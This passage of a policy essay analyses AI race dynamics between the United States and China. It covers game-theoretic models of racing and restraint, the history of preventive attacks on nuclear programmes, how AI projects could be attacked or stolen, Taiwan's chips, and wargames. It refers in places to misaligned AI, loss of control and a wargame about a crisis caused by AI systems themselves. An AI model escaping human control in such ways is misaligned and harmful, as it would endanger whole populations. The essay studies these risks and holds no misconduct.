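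In the model, a team with no competitors would choose total safety, and the chance of disaster would be zero. Every disaster in the model therefore results from competition, but only because the model assumes that enough care makes AI perfectly safe. If alignment is too hard for even a careful developer, some risk would remain without a race.

The risk that a competitor adds also depends on how many teams are already racing. With no information, and with µ and enmity both at 1, a second team raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50 per cent, but a fifth raises it only from 75 to 80 per cent. If four American companies would race each other anyway, a Chinese rival might add little danger just by taking part. It would add much more if it made everyone more hostile. Going from four teams with an enmity of 0.5 to five with an enmity of 1 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

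### When restraint is stable

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent. People who think an AI race is inevitable often have this structure in mind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when an AI race has this structure.

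In one model, two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by diverting resources from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from misalignment, misuse and instability between the great powers.

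Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The table shows what one of the countries can expect.

| | If the shared cost is 10 | If the shared cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

When the cost is 10, the country should accelerate whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 26 if the rival accelerates. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 40, accelerating against a cautious rival lowers the country's payoff from 60 to 44. Restraint is then stable, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to accelerate.

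The game changes when the cost, c, exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by at most 50 percentage points, so a cost of half the advantage of being first (A − B, or 80 here) would always be enough. Summaries of Abraham and her co-authors' result sometimes overstate the threshold by saying that the cost must exceed the full advantage.

A high cost makes restraint possible but does not ensure it. If the country expects its rival to accelerate, it still gains by accelerating too, because its payoff is 20 instead of −4. That gain is 24 in both columns, because once the rival accelerates, the country bears the shared cost whatever it does.

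Game theorists call a game with these two stable outcomes a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's essay on an online forum, gives a test for which game applies. Let W be the value of winning with an aligned system, M the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds, each side gets 0. A side that builds alone gets (1 − q)W − qM, so it would rather join a pause if q is greater than W/(W + M). That threshold is 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad.

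The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could work for AGI only if the chance of doom were well above 50 per cent. Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a misaligned AGI is the same act as unleashing it. The essay correctly notes that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. However, how bad losing would be still affects how much a government must trust its rival before it will hold back.

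Restraint also requires both governments to agree that the danger is serious, because one sceptical government is enough to start the race. Suppose in the RAND game that China puts the shared cost at 40 and the United States puts it at 10. The United States then accelerates regardless of what China does. If China knows this, it accelerates too, even though it believes both countries would be three times better off if neither did.

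### Playing the game more than once

Governments can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated game. Each round has a probability p of ending without AGI. Until AGI arrives, a country earns C per round if both are cautious, and F if it accelerates while its rival is cautious. If each country must keep the same strategy throughout, mutual caution is stable when C − F exceeds ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

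With the illustrative numbers above and a shared cost of 10, the last bracket is 14. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the payoff from caution must exceed the payoff from accelerating alone by about 1.6 per round. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be 14. A government that expects AGI next year is therefore much harder to restrain than one that expects it in ten years, even if both see the same prize and the same danger.

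Countries that can react to each other can also cooperate by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If AGI is distant enough, this threat can sustain restraint as long as both countries earn more per round when both are cautious than when both race. But the threat works only if each country can detect a breach, which is why the RAND analysis emphasizes verification so heavily.

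Repeated play does not help in every model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts with a game in which cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, yet they end up sabotaging each other. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

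### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), the finance scholar David Tan argues that economists' usual advice about irreversible investments fails in a race for AGI. They advise a company to delay such an investment when the outcome is very uncertain, and to delay longer when a mistake would cost more.

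In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The state that deploys (the leader) pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is aligned and produces a prize V, of which the other state (the follower) gets a share S. Otherwise the system is misaligned, and each state loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
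- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys if it would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether it leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. As long as the follower's share, S, is less than half, leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). Because D does not appear in this threshold, Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe would not make either state more careful.

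Suppose that the chance of alignment, π, is 0.6, the prize, V, is 100, S is 0, I is 10 and D is 1,000. Leading yields 60 − 400 − 10, or −350, and following yields −400. Each state therefore wants to deploy first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. With the other values unchanged, this holds whenever the prize exceeds about 17. Even if π were only 0.2, leading would yield −790 and following −800, so both states would still want to deploy first.

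A state that cared only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would wait for a much larger prize, because leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is about 683 in the example. Tan calls this the survival threshold, and calls the lower figure of 17 the preemption threshold. In the range between them, which he calls the "suicide region", states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region's width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, here about 667. (The paper reverses this subtraction, which would make the width negative.) Raising D raises the survival threshold but not the preemption threshold, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

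Even a threshold of 683 is too low for the two states together, because the leader counts only its own loss. A planner who cared about both states would wait until the prize exceeded 1,350. A planner who also cared about all the other countries that a misaligned superintelligence could destroy would set the threshold higher still.

The incentive to lead grows if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each puts its own chance of alignment at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50 per cent. Following now yields −500, so the gain from leading rises from 50 to 150. The extra 100, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the size of the catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. In this case, a larger catastrophe strengthens the incentive to lead. If D were 10,000, the premium would be 1,000. A state could even want to deploy a system with no economic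 value, just to keep its rival from deploying first.

If each state believes it is safer than the other, they cannot both be right. Tan sees the same belief in the public statements of American AI executives, including Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors. Rendall and colleagues add that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

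Tan also expects little from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens governments without destroying them. In his model, it would raise their estimate of D, which would either have no effect on the race or, if each side trusts itself more than its rival, strengthen the incentive to race. But an accident could also lower a government's confidence in its own competence. If it came to believe that its chance of alignment was 50 per cent and its rival's was 60 per cent, leading would yield −460 and following −400, so it would prefer to let the rival go first.

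### If waiting could make the rival wait

Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that more time would not make the rival's system safer. If either assumption is false, D no longer cancels.

A state that dropped out of the race might let its rival slow down. Tan assumes that alignment improves with research time, with diminishing returns, so that raising the chance of alignment from 60 to 90 per cent would take about two and a half times as long. In the example, a much smaller improvement would be enough to make following better than leading, which yields −350. The rival would need to raise its chance of alignment above 65 per cent.

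The other assumption matters more. Suppose there is some chance, r, that if one state waits the other will wait too, leaving both with a payoff of 0. Waiting then yields −400 × (1 − r), which is better than −350 once r is above 12.5 per cent. More generally, when the follower's share is zero, waiting is better if r exceeds (πV − I)/((1 − π)D). Because D is in the denominator, a worse catastrophe now lowers the r needed to justify waiting.

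| Shared loss if misaligned | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Deployment pays for its own sake if V exceeds | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival waits exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −40 | 83 | Never |
| 1,000 | −350 | −400 | 683 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | −3,950 | −4,000 | 6,683 | 1.25% |

Leading is worth 50 more than following in every row, as Tan says. But the last column shows how strongly the prospect of catastrophe can deter a government that thinks its rival might match its restraint. With a loss of 10,000, even a 2 per cent chance of the rival doing so would be enough to deter it.

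These figures make restraint look too attractive in one respect, because they leave out the fear of domination. The follower gets 0 if the leader's AGI is aligned, the same as if nobody had deployed anything. If living under a dominant rival were instead worth −200 to the follower, following would yield −520, and waiting would make sense only if the rival had at least a one-in-three chance of waiting too. A government that fears losing the race could still choose restraint, but it would need more assurance that its rival will do the same.

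Tan says that the RAND model describes governments before a race begins, when they can still choose, whereas his own describes a race already under way. Judging by the evidence about their aims, the American and Chinese governments are closer to the situation in the RAND model. China does not appear to be running a crash programme for superintelligence, and the United States has been selling it advanced chips. Tan's assumptions better fit a later moment, when one government learns that the other is weeks from deploying and there is no time to negotiate. Tan says his model is consistent with the acceleration of AI development in 2024 and 2025, when experts were warning of extinction. The acceleration is equally consistent with leaders not believing the warnings, or with companies chasing profits.

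### Why nuclear deterrence is different

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows why the size of the catastrophe restrains states under MAD. In his formula for a nuclear first strike, π is the chance of success and D is the damage from retaliation. With the same numbers, attacking still yields −350, but waiting yields about 0 because each side's ability to retaliate also deters the other from attacking. A rational government therefore waits, and a larger D gives it more reason to do so.

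Mutually assured destruction (MAD) and Tan's race carry the same prospect of terrible damage. A country can avoid it under MAD by doing nothing, but a country that does nothing in Tan's race still suffers it if its rival's system turns out to be misaligned.

The forum essay notes that waiting is not perfectly safe under MAD either, because retaliatory forces are never completely secure. A country certain that its enemy is about to attack may limit the damage by attacking first. On this view MAD is itself a stag hunt, in which restraint depends on each side's confidence that the other will hold back.

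A nuclear arsenal that remained effective would reduce the pressure to go first in an AI race, because it would protect the loser from conquest. But a country with such an arsenal could still lose everything to a misaligned system that another country had deployed, so the arsenal would do more to reduce the danger of war than the danger of misalignment.

### Changing the incentives

Tan proposes penalizing only the leader for an unsafe deployment, for example by requiring it to put money into escrow beforehand. The penalty would have to be twice the cost of global ruin (2D, or 2,000 in the example) to align a state's decision with the interests of both, and Tan admits that no company or government could post that much. A smaller penalty would still help, since anything above 125 would make following better than leading in the example. A regulator could hold the money for companies in one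 country, but the United States and China have no authority above them that could take it.

He also suggests sharing the prize. If the follower were sure of half, no state would gain by leading. In the example, a share of about 42 per cent would remove the incentive, and about 49 per cent would make states wait as long as the planner would. The difficulty is commitment, because nobody could make a state that had just won overwhelming power keep its promise to give up nearly half the gains.

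The follower's share, S, could also be large without any promise or treaty. If AI develops gradually and a country can prosper in second place, as Kahl expects, S is already well above zero. The preemption threshold rises with S and becomes infinite when S reaches one half. Tan's race is therefore most dangerous if AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, which Tan presupposes by assuming that S is close to zero.

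The models seem to contradict each other on whether information about rivals reduces the danger. In Armstrong's model it makes matters worse, while in RAND's model countries need it to cooperate. Tan thinks it would both help and hurt. Reliable monitoring would let a leader relax while its rival was far behind, but a rival that saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

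Much of the contradiction arises because the two models consider different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, so they know when to gamble, while RAND's countries learn whether their rivals are keeping to a slower pace, so they can keep to it too. Ideally, governments would verify conduct without revealing who was ahead. That would be difficult in practice, since an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory is not training a dangerous system can probably also see how close it is to having one.

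### Numbers that nobody has measured

None of these models estimates the probability of a real catastrophe. Their inputs include the value of winning, the chance of alignment and the hostility between competitors, and nobody has measured any of these for the United States and China. Tan says that D and π cannot be observed in practice. The percentages in the tables above follow from numbers chosen to make the arithmetic clear.

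The models also treat each country as one person who weighs gains and losses consistently, but a president, a general and the head of a company may face different payoffs. One reader of the forum essay suggested that a leader might race in the hope that superintelligence would cure ageing and save his own life. Such a leader could accept a risk that his country would not.

The models also cannot separate the danger of war from the danger of misalignment. In Armstrong's and Tan's models, disasters come only from the AI system, so the models leave out the possibility that a frightened rival attacks first. RAND's model includes conflict between great powers, but combines it with misalignment and misuse in a single cost, c. Two countries could face the same value of c whether nearly all of it came from the risk of war or none of it did, but the remedies would be different.

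The models can show how a small difference in beliefs changes whether a government should race. For example, a government might consider losing control nine times as bad as winning is good. By the forum essay's test, if it puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent, it should race even against a rival that has stopped. At 15 per cent, it should stop if it trusts its rival to do the same. No existing measurement could show which figure was right.

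## What past preventive attacks show

Formal models can show when a government would gain by attacking a rival's AI programme, but whether governments do attack in those conditions has to be judged from history. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, the technology that states have tried hardest to keep from each other.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether AGI would tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They assumed rapid technical progress and analyzed only the politics. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Both versions examine three scenarios and find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on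 AGI than to prevent one.

According to the RAND study quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the pressure to attack depends on what kind of shift in power a government expects, how well force would prevent that shift, what the government would lose by using force, and whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and that whoever gets it first will keep the advantage.

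The finding about monopolies is surprising because most writing on the subject, including the MAIM proposal, focuses more on the danger from the country that is behind. The four variables suggest a reason. A country with the only AGI would know that the technology worked and might already have better weapons because of it. A country trying to stop the leader would have to guess what AGI could do, and would be attacking a stronger opponent.

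The United States had a comparable monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Some Americans favoured preventive war, but the government's policy paper NSC-68 rejected the idea in 1950, and the Air Force suspended a general who had advocated it in public. There were also practical reasons for restraint. The American arsenal was small at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was more time. In mid-1949 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A country with AGI might face fewer of these obstacles, so the American example is only mildly reassuring.

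### The record of attacks

Famous cases are a poor guide on their own, because people remember bombings better than decisions not to bomb. In 2010 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a dataset of all the instances they could find, from 1941 to 2000, in which a state attacked or considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. Officials in both the United States and China could point to the fighting between their troops in Korea and to their very different foreign policies, and American officials could also describe China as highly autocratic.

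Many of the actual attacks came during existing wars. In the Second World War, Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. A government already at war risks much less by attacking another target than a government at peace does by attacking its first.

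Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets that did not have nuclear weapons, so their results cannot show how often a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival. The table includes two nuclear-armed targets and some cases from after 2000.

| Attacker and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What the attacker did | Delay | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | Considered an attack and decided against it | None | None |
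| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a few | Hinted at an attack, then negotiated | None | None |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Bombed the Osirak reactor | Disputed | None at the time |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | No | Bombed a reactor | Apparently permanent | None |
| United States and Israel (by most accounts) and Iran, about 2009–10 | No | Damaged centrifuges with the Stuxnet worm | Estimates range from very little to two years | Possibly cyberattacks on American banks |
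| United States and North Korea, about 2010 | Yes, a few | Reportedly tried a similar worm | None | None known |
| Israel and the United States and Iran, 2025 | No | Bombed nuclear sites; Israel also killed scientists | Early estimates ranged from a few months to two years | Missiles fired at Israel and at an American base |

The Syrian case is the clearest success. Israel destroyed the reactor before it was working, then kept quiet so that President Assad would not be humiliated into responding. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and cleared the site. There is no sign that it tried again.

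Osirak is a more doubtful success, though it is often cited as one. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor outside Baghdad in June 1981, and Iraq, which was busy fighting Iran, did not strike back. But the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and inspectors and French technicians would have watched it closely. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined weapons programme, which ran until the Gulf War of 1991.

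Stuxnet was milder and harder to trace. It made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran removed about a thousand centrifuges and replaced them within months. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with flooding American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013. Many analysts saw the attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet, although Iran was also angry about sanctions.

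The attack of June 2025 was far larger. Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and American aircraft dropped very heavy bombs on the enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about thirty people. It also fired on an American base in Qatar after giving a warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran was again in open conflict with the United States.

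Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, and the time it would have needed to make enough for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could also monitor its nuclear work. The delay was about as long as the more optimistic estimates for Stuxnet or the bombing, and it came without the retaliation. But it lasted only until the agreement broke down after the United States withdrew in 2018.

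### When the target can retaliate

The Soviet threats of 1969 come closest to an attack by one nuclear power on another's weapons programme. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch in Washington how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways of delivering one. Its leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October. The two governments held talks instead of fighting. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack or only to frighten China into negotiating.

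China's few weapons may have deterred the Soviet Union, but the prospect of a long land war against the world's most populous country may have done so too. Five years earlier, the United States had held back even though China had no bomb yet. President Kennedy's envoy had raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1963 and found him uninterested in acting against it. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. State Department analysts had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack would probably delay the programme by only a few years.

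Covert sabotage of a nuclear-armed country seems easier for governments to accept. Reuters reported in 2015 that about five years earlier the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea, which had already tested a nuclear device, but could not get the worm into the country's isolated computers. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had also ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Many of the missiles failed, though nobody outside the two governments knows how many would have failed anyway. These reports support the view that nuclear powers will sabotage each other's technology. But North Korea went on to build the warheads and the missiles, which fits the critics' view that sabotage on this scale will not stop a determined state.

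Nuclear weapons do not prevent every open attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and used them to destroy or damage long-range bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, so it had less to fear from escalation than a country at peace would.

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and no rival government bombed any of their programmes to stop them. Israel bombed Iraq and Syria, and neither ever built a nuclear weapon. But Israel chose to attack two weak neighbours that were still years from having one, so these attacks don't show that bombing works. The countries that succeeded include the United States, the Soviet Union and China, which would have been far more dangerous to attack. An AI race between the United States and China resembles those cases much more than Israel's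 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

### How AI differs as a target

Iraq could not copy its Osirak reactor, but an AI developer can keep copies of a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers, in several places. If an attack destroyed a data centre and the chips running the model, engineers could restore the model wherever they had enough other chips. To prevent this, an attacker would have to destroy computing power throughout the country. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that the American AI industry is already hard to attack effectively because it is so large and varied.

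Government control could make a superintelligence project easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state trying to protect the project from spies would probably centralise it to an extreme degree, which would make it more vulnerable to a single military attack. Spreading the work across many sites would make the project harder to destroy but easier to steal from.

A rival could also steal a copy of an AI model instead of using force, which was not an option with Iran's enrichment plant. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to use the technology more effectively. China would then want American laboratories to keep running so that it could spy on them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI belonging to a private company.

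AI progress is harder to see than a nuclear reactor. Before Israel bombed Syria's reactor, it had photographs taken inside the building. Photographs from inside a data centre would show racks of chips, whether the chips were training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks a government with spies in its rival's leading project would still know a fair amount about its progress.

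Even nuclear programmes could be hard to assess. In August 1964 American intelligence judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one in October. The bomb used enriched uranium instead of the plutonium American analysts had expected, so bombing China's plutonium plants would not have prevented the test.

Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that a government at war will attack commercial data centres, and that missiles and drones can reach them. But Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, the host countries have no nuclear weapons, and the conflict with the United States was already under way. The attack is therefore poor evidence of whether China would bomb a data centre in Virginia in peacetime, but better evidence of what China or the United States might do if they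 were already fighting each other over something else.

### Ambiguity and belief

Sarah Kreps, who worked on the dataset of nuclear attacks, argues in the same volume as Mueller that the most dangerous period will come before AGI arrives. Governments will know that something powerful is coming, but not how far their rivals have progressed, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that it would be safer to reach AGI quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, than to prolong this uncertainty. AGI might then help keep the peace by predicting how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions.

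The nuclear record only partly supports this. Uncertainty can make a rival more frightening, but it also makes the rival harder to attack. In 1964 the United States could not be sure of finding every important Chinese facility, which was one reason to hold back. Israel attacked Syria when it knew exactly what the target was. More openness would therefore not always reassure a government. If it revealed that a rival was about to pull decisively ahead, the government would know both that it had to act soon and where to strike.

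Burdette and Demelash find that leaders are more tempted to attack when they expect power to shift rapidly, so a shorter period of doubt could also be more dangerous. Kreps acknowledges that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secret could be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. She proposes opening up in small steps that each side can verify, such as tracking computing power and energy use. These steps would be valuable at any speed, and they seem to account for most of the benefit she expects from going fast.

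Her argument also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short no matter what governments do.

Mueller puts more weight on what leaders believe about the technology than on how fast it develops. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a clear example. The American and British governments said that Iraq had illegal weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Investigators later found that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Governments can just as easily believe something false about AI.

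Specialists disagree widely about what superintelligence would bring. Delaney thinks a country that developed it alone would be more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader, who had looked into the question earlier that year, replied that he put the chance below 10 per cent. He expected governments to be sceptical too, and to consider a rival's success far from sufficient reason to attack. The two estimates would support very different policies, and a president might hear either from a trusted adviser.

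Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, describes a resulting dilemma. If experts persuade politicians that AI will transform the balance of power, they may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say nothing, governments will not prepare. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he admits that its government has little influence over companies that exaggerate to attract investors. Warnings about misalignment raise a similar problem, because they could also convince leaders that a rival's project might be catastrophic. The safer course is probably to be accurate about both the danger and the uncertainty, since confident predictions of a permanent victory would alarm a rival most.

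Some people in Washington have begun to discuss attacks openly. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, urged the government to study how it might stop China from reaching AGI first, including by espionage, cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes, who does not speak for the government, was worried that China might make a surprise breakthrough although it is now behind, so his proposal is closer to protecting a lead than to a losing state's last resort. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it the height of recklessness to bomb data centres because of how China might use them in the future.

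### Averting an attack

Mueller argues that the AI race would cause more wars only if it made leaders more interested in attacking and deterrence then failed. He thinks people pay too much attention to the first condition. Hostility between states is common, but wars between them are rare, especially since 1945. He sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

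Mueller's own counterexample is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off the oil that Japan's armed forces depended on, and Japan attacked a much stronger country because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose the race decisively. American controls on advanced chips are a milder version of the oil embargo. They slow China's AI companies without threatening to halt its economy or armed forces, and China can still make its own chips. The controls would resemble the embargo more closely if China's leaders came to see advanced computing as necessary for the country's survival.

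A government can try to discourage an attack by protecting its AI industry, threatening to retaliate or making peace more attractive. Protection includes hiding or hardening important sites, and having enough spare capacity that no single loss is crippling. It threatens nobody, and it doesn't depend on the attacker believing a threat. But the defender has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Private companies may also resist paying for duplicate facilities. Mueller recommends having experts act as attackers, because the most serious weaknesses may not be the obvious ones.

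A threat to retaliate is most credible against a large attack. Mueller thinks a few strikes with low casualties would not be enough to cripple the American AI industry, and an attack large enough to do so would risk war with a nuclear power. Nuclear retaliation would not be believable against an attack below a certain size, but neither side knows exactly what that size is. Hidden attacks are harder still to deter. Attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage, as Stuxnet did, but even a small attack can start a conflict that grows.

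Reassurance might involve sharing technology or opening projects to outside scrutiny. Mueller says such incentives work best when the benefits last as long as both sides behave well, as they were supposed to under the Iran agreement. He also warns against assuming that the United States and China will always be as hostile as they are now. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, less than eight years after American officials debated attacking China's nuclear programme.

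These approaches can interfere with each other. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it stronger, and deploying missiles to make retaliation credible can look like preparing to strike first. Mueller therefore favours measures with few side effects, such as better ways of identifying who carried out a cyberattack.

### Taiwan's chips

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even if neither tried to stop an AGI project. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has had no formal commitment to defend it since their mutual defence treaty lapsed in 1980. The dispute is much older than modern AI, but AI has raised the value of what a war there would put at risk, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's.

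This gives the United States another reason to defend Taiwan. China's incentives are mixed. Taking the island might not give it working chip factories, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML could disable their most advanced machines remotely if China invaded. But a blockade could deny Taiwan's chips to American companies without China attacking American territory. Export controls strengthen the incentive to blockade, because the less China is allowed to buy from Taiwan's factories, the less it loses if they stop.

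A blockade would be a slow way to sabotage AI. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, so a blockade might hardly affect an intelligence explosion that was only months away. China would have to act years ahead, when it was least certain that superintelligence was coming. A blockade would also damage China's own trade and risk war with the United States, so China is unlikely to act over chips alone. Chips are more likely to influence a government that is already considering force for other reasons.

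AI could widen a war that had started for other reasons. Mueller notes that in a conflict over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on its government or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Governments would then be much less reluctant to attack data centres than in peacetime, as they were with reactors during the Iran-Iraq war. A government that would never have started a war over superintelligence might use one already under way to set back its rival's AI programme.

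## What wargames and simulations show

No past crisis has involved AGI, so researchers have studied simulated crises instead. In some simulations, people play governments and companies competing to build advanced AI, so that researchers can explore how an AI race might unfold. In others, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play national leaders in a military crisis. Researchers use these to explore how an AI system might behave if a government consulted it during a crisis, mostly in older kinds of dispute, such as a contested border.

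### People playing an AI race

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers turned it into a tabletop game with firmer rules the next year. Players represent governments, including those of the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Every team tries to build AI powerful enough to transform society.

The game's three lead facilitators described what they learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They thought racing made the simulated world less stable and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Agreements between states came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

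These lessons are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. An independent party conducted structured interviews with the facilitators, but their account describes patterns and does not include the number of games that ended in war, in agreement or with a misaligned system.

The rules also settled some matters in advance. When players are assigned to build transformative AI, their choices cannot show whether real governments would race for it. The designer also has to decide how likely a careless team is to cause a disaster. If the designer sets that chance at 50 per cent, about half of the careless teams will cause one, whatever the real risk is.

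The game is more useful for tracing how one decision leads to another. Players may sign an agreement and then suspect each other of breaking it. Abraham and colleagues analysed this situation mathematically, and in their analysis restraint depends on each side being able to detect a breach. People arguing about whether a rival has cheated may come up with excuses and ways to hide a breach that a mathematical model would leave out.

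RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. In its "Day After" games, players face a crisis that advanced AI has already caused. Rich Girven of RAND says they provide feedback in a policy field that is still largely speculative.

In an exercise called Two Moonshots, players considered how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who thought it would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

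The players disagreed about how forcefully to act even though they faced the same scenario, which fits Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology. Bypassing the usual procedures could also increase both main dangers, because officials would have less time to consider whether to confront China and whether an American system was safe to use.

Another exercise, Robot Insurgency, simulated a crisis caused by AI systems themselves. According to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made beforehand. Resilient infrastructure would also help against a Chinese attack, and Mazarr recommends it as a way to keep the peace. Preparing for one danger can therefore reduce the other, at least when the preparation is defensive.

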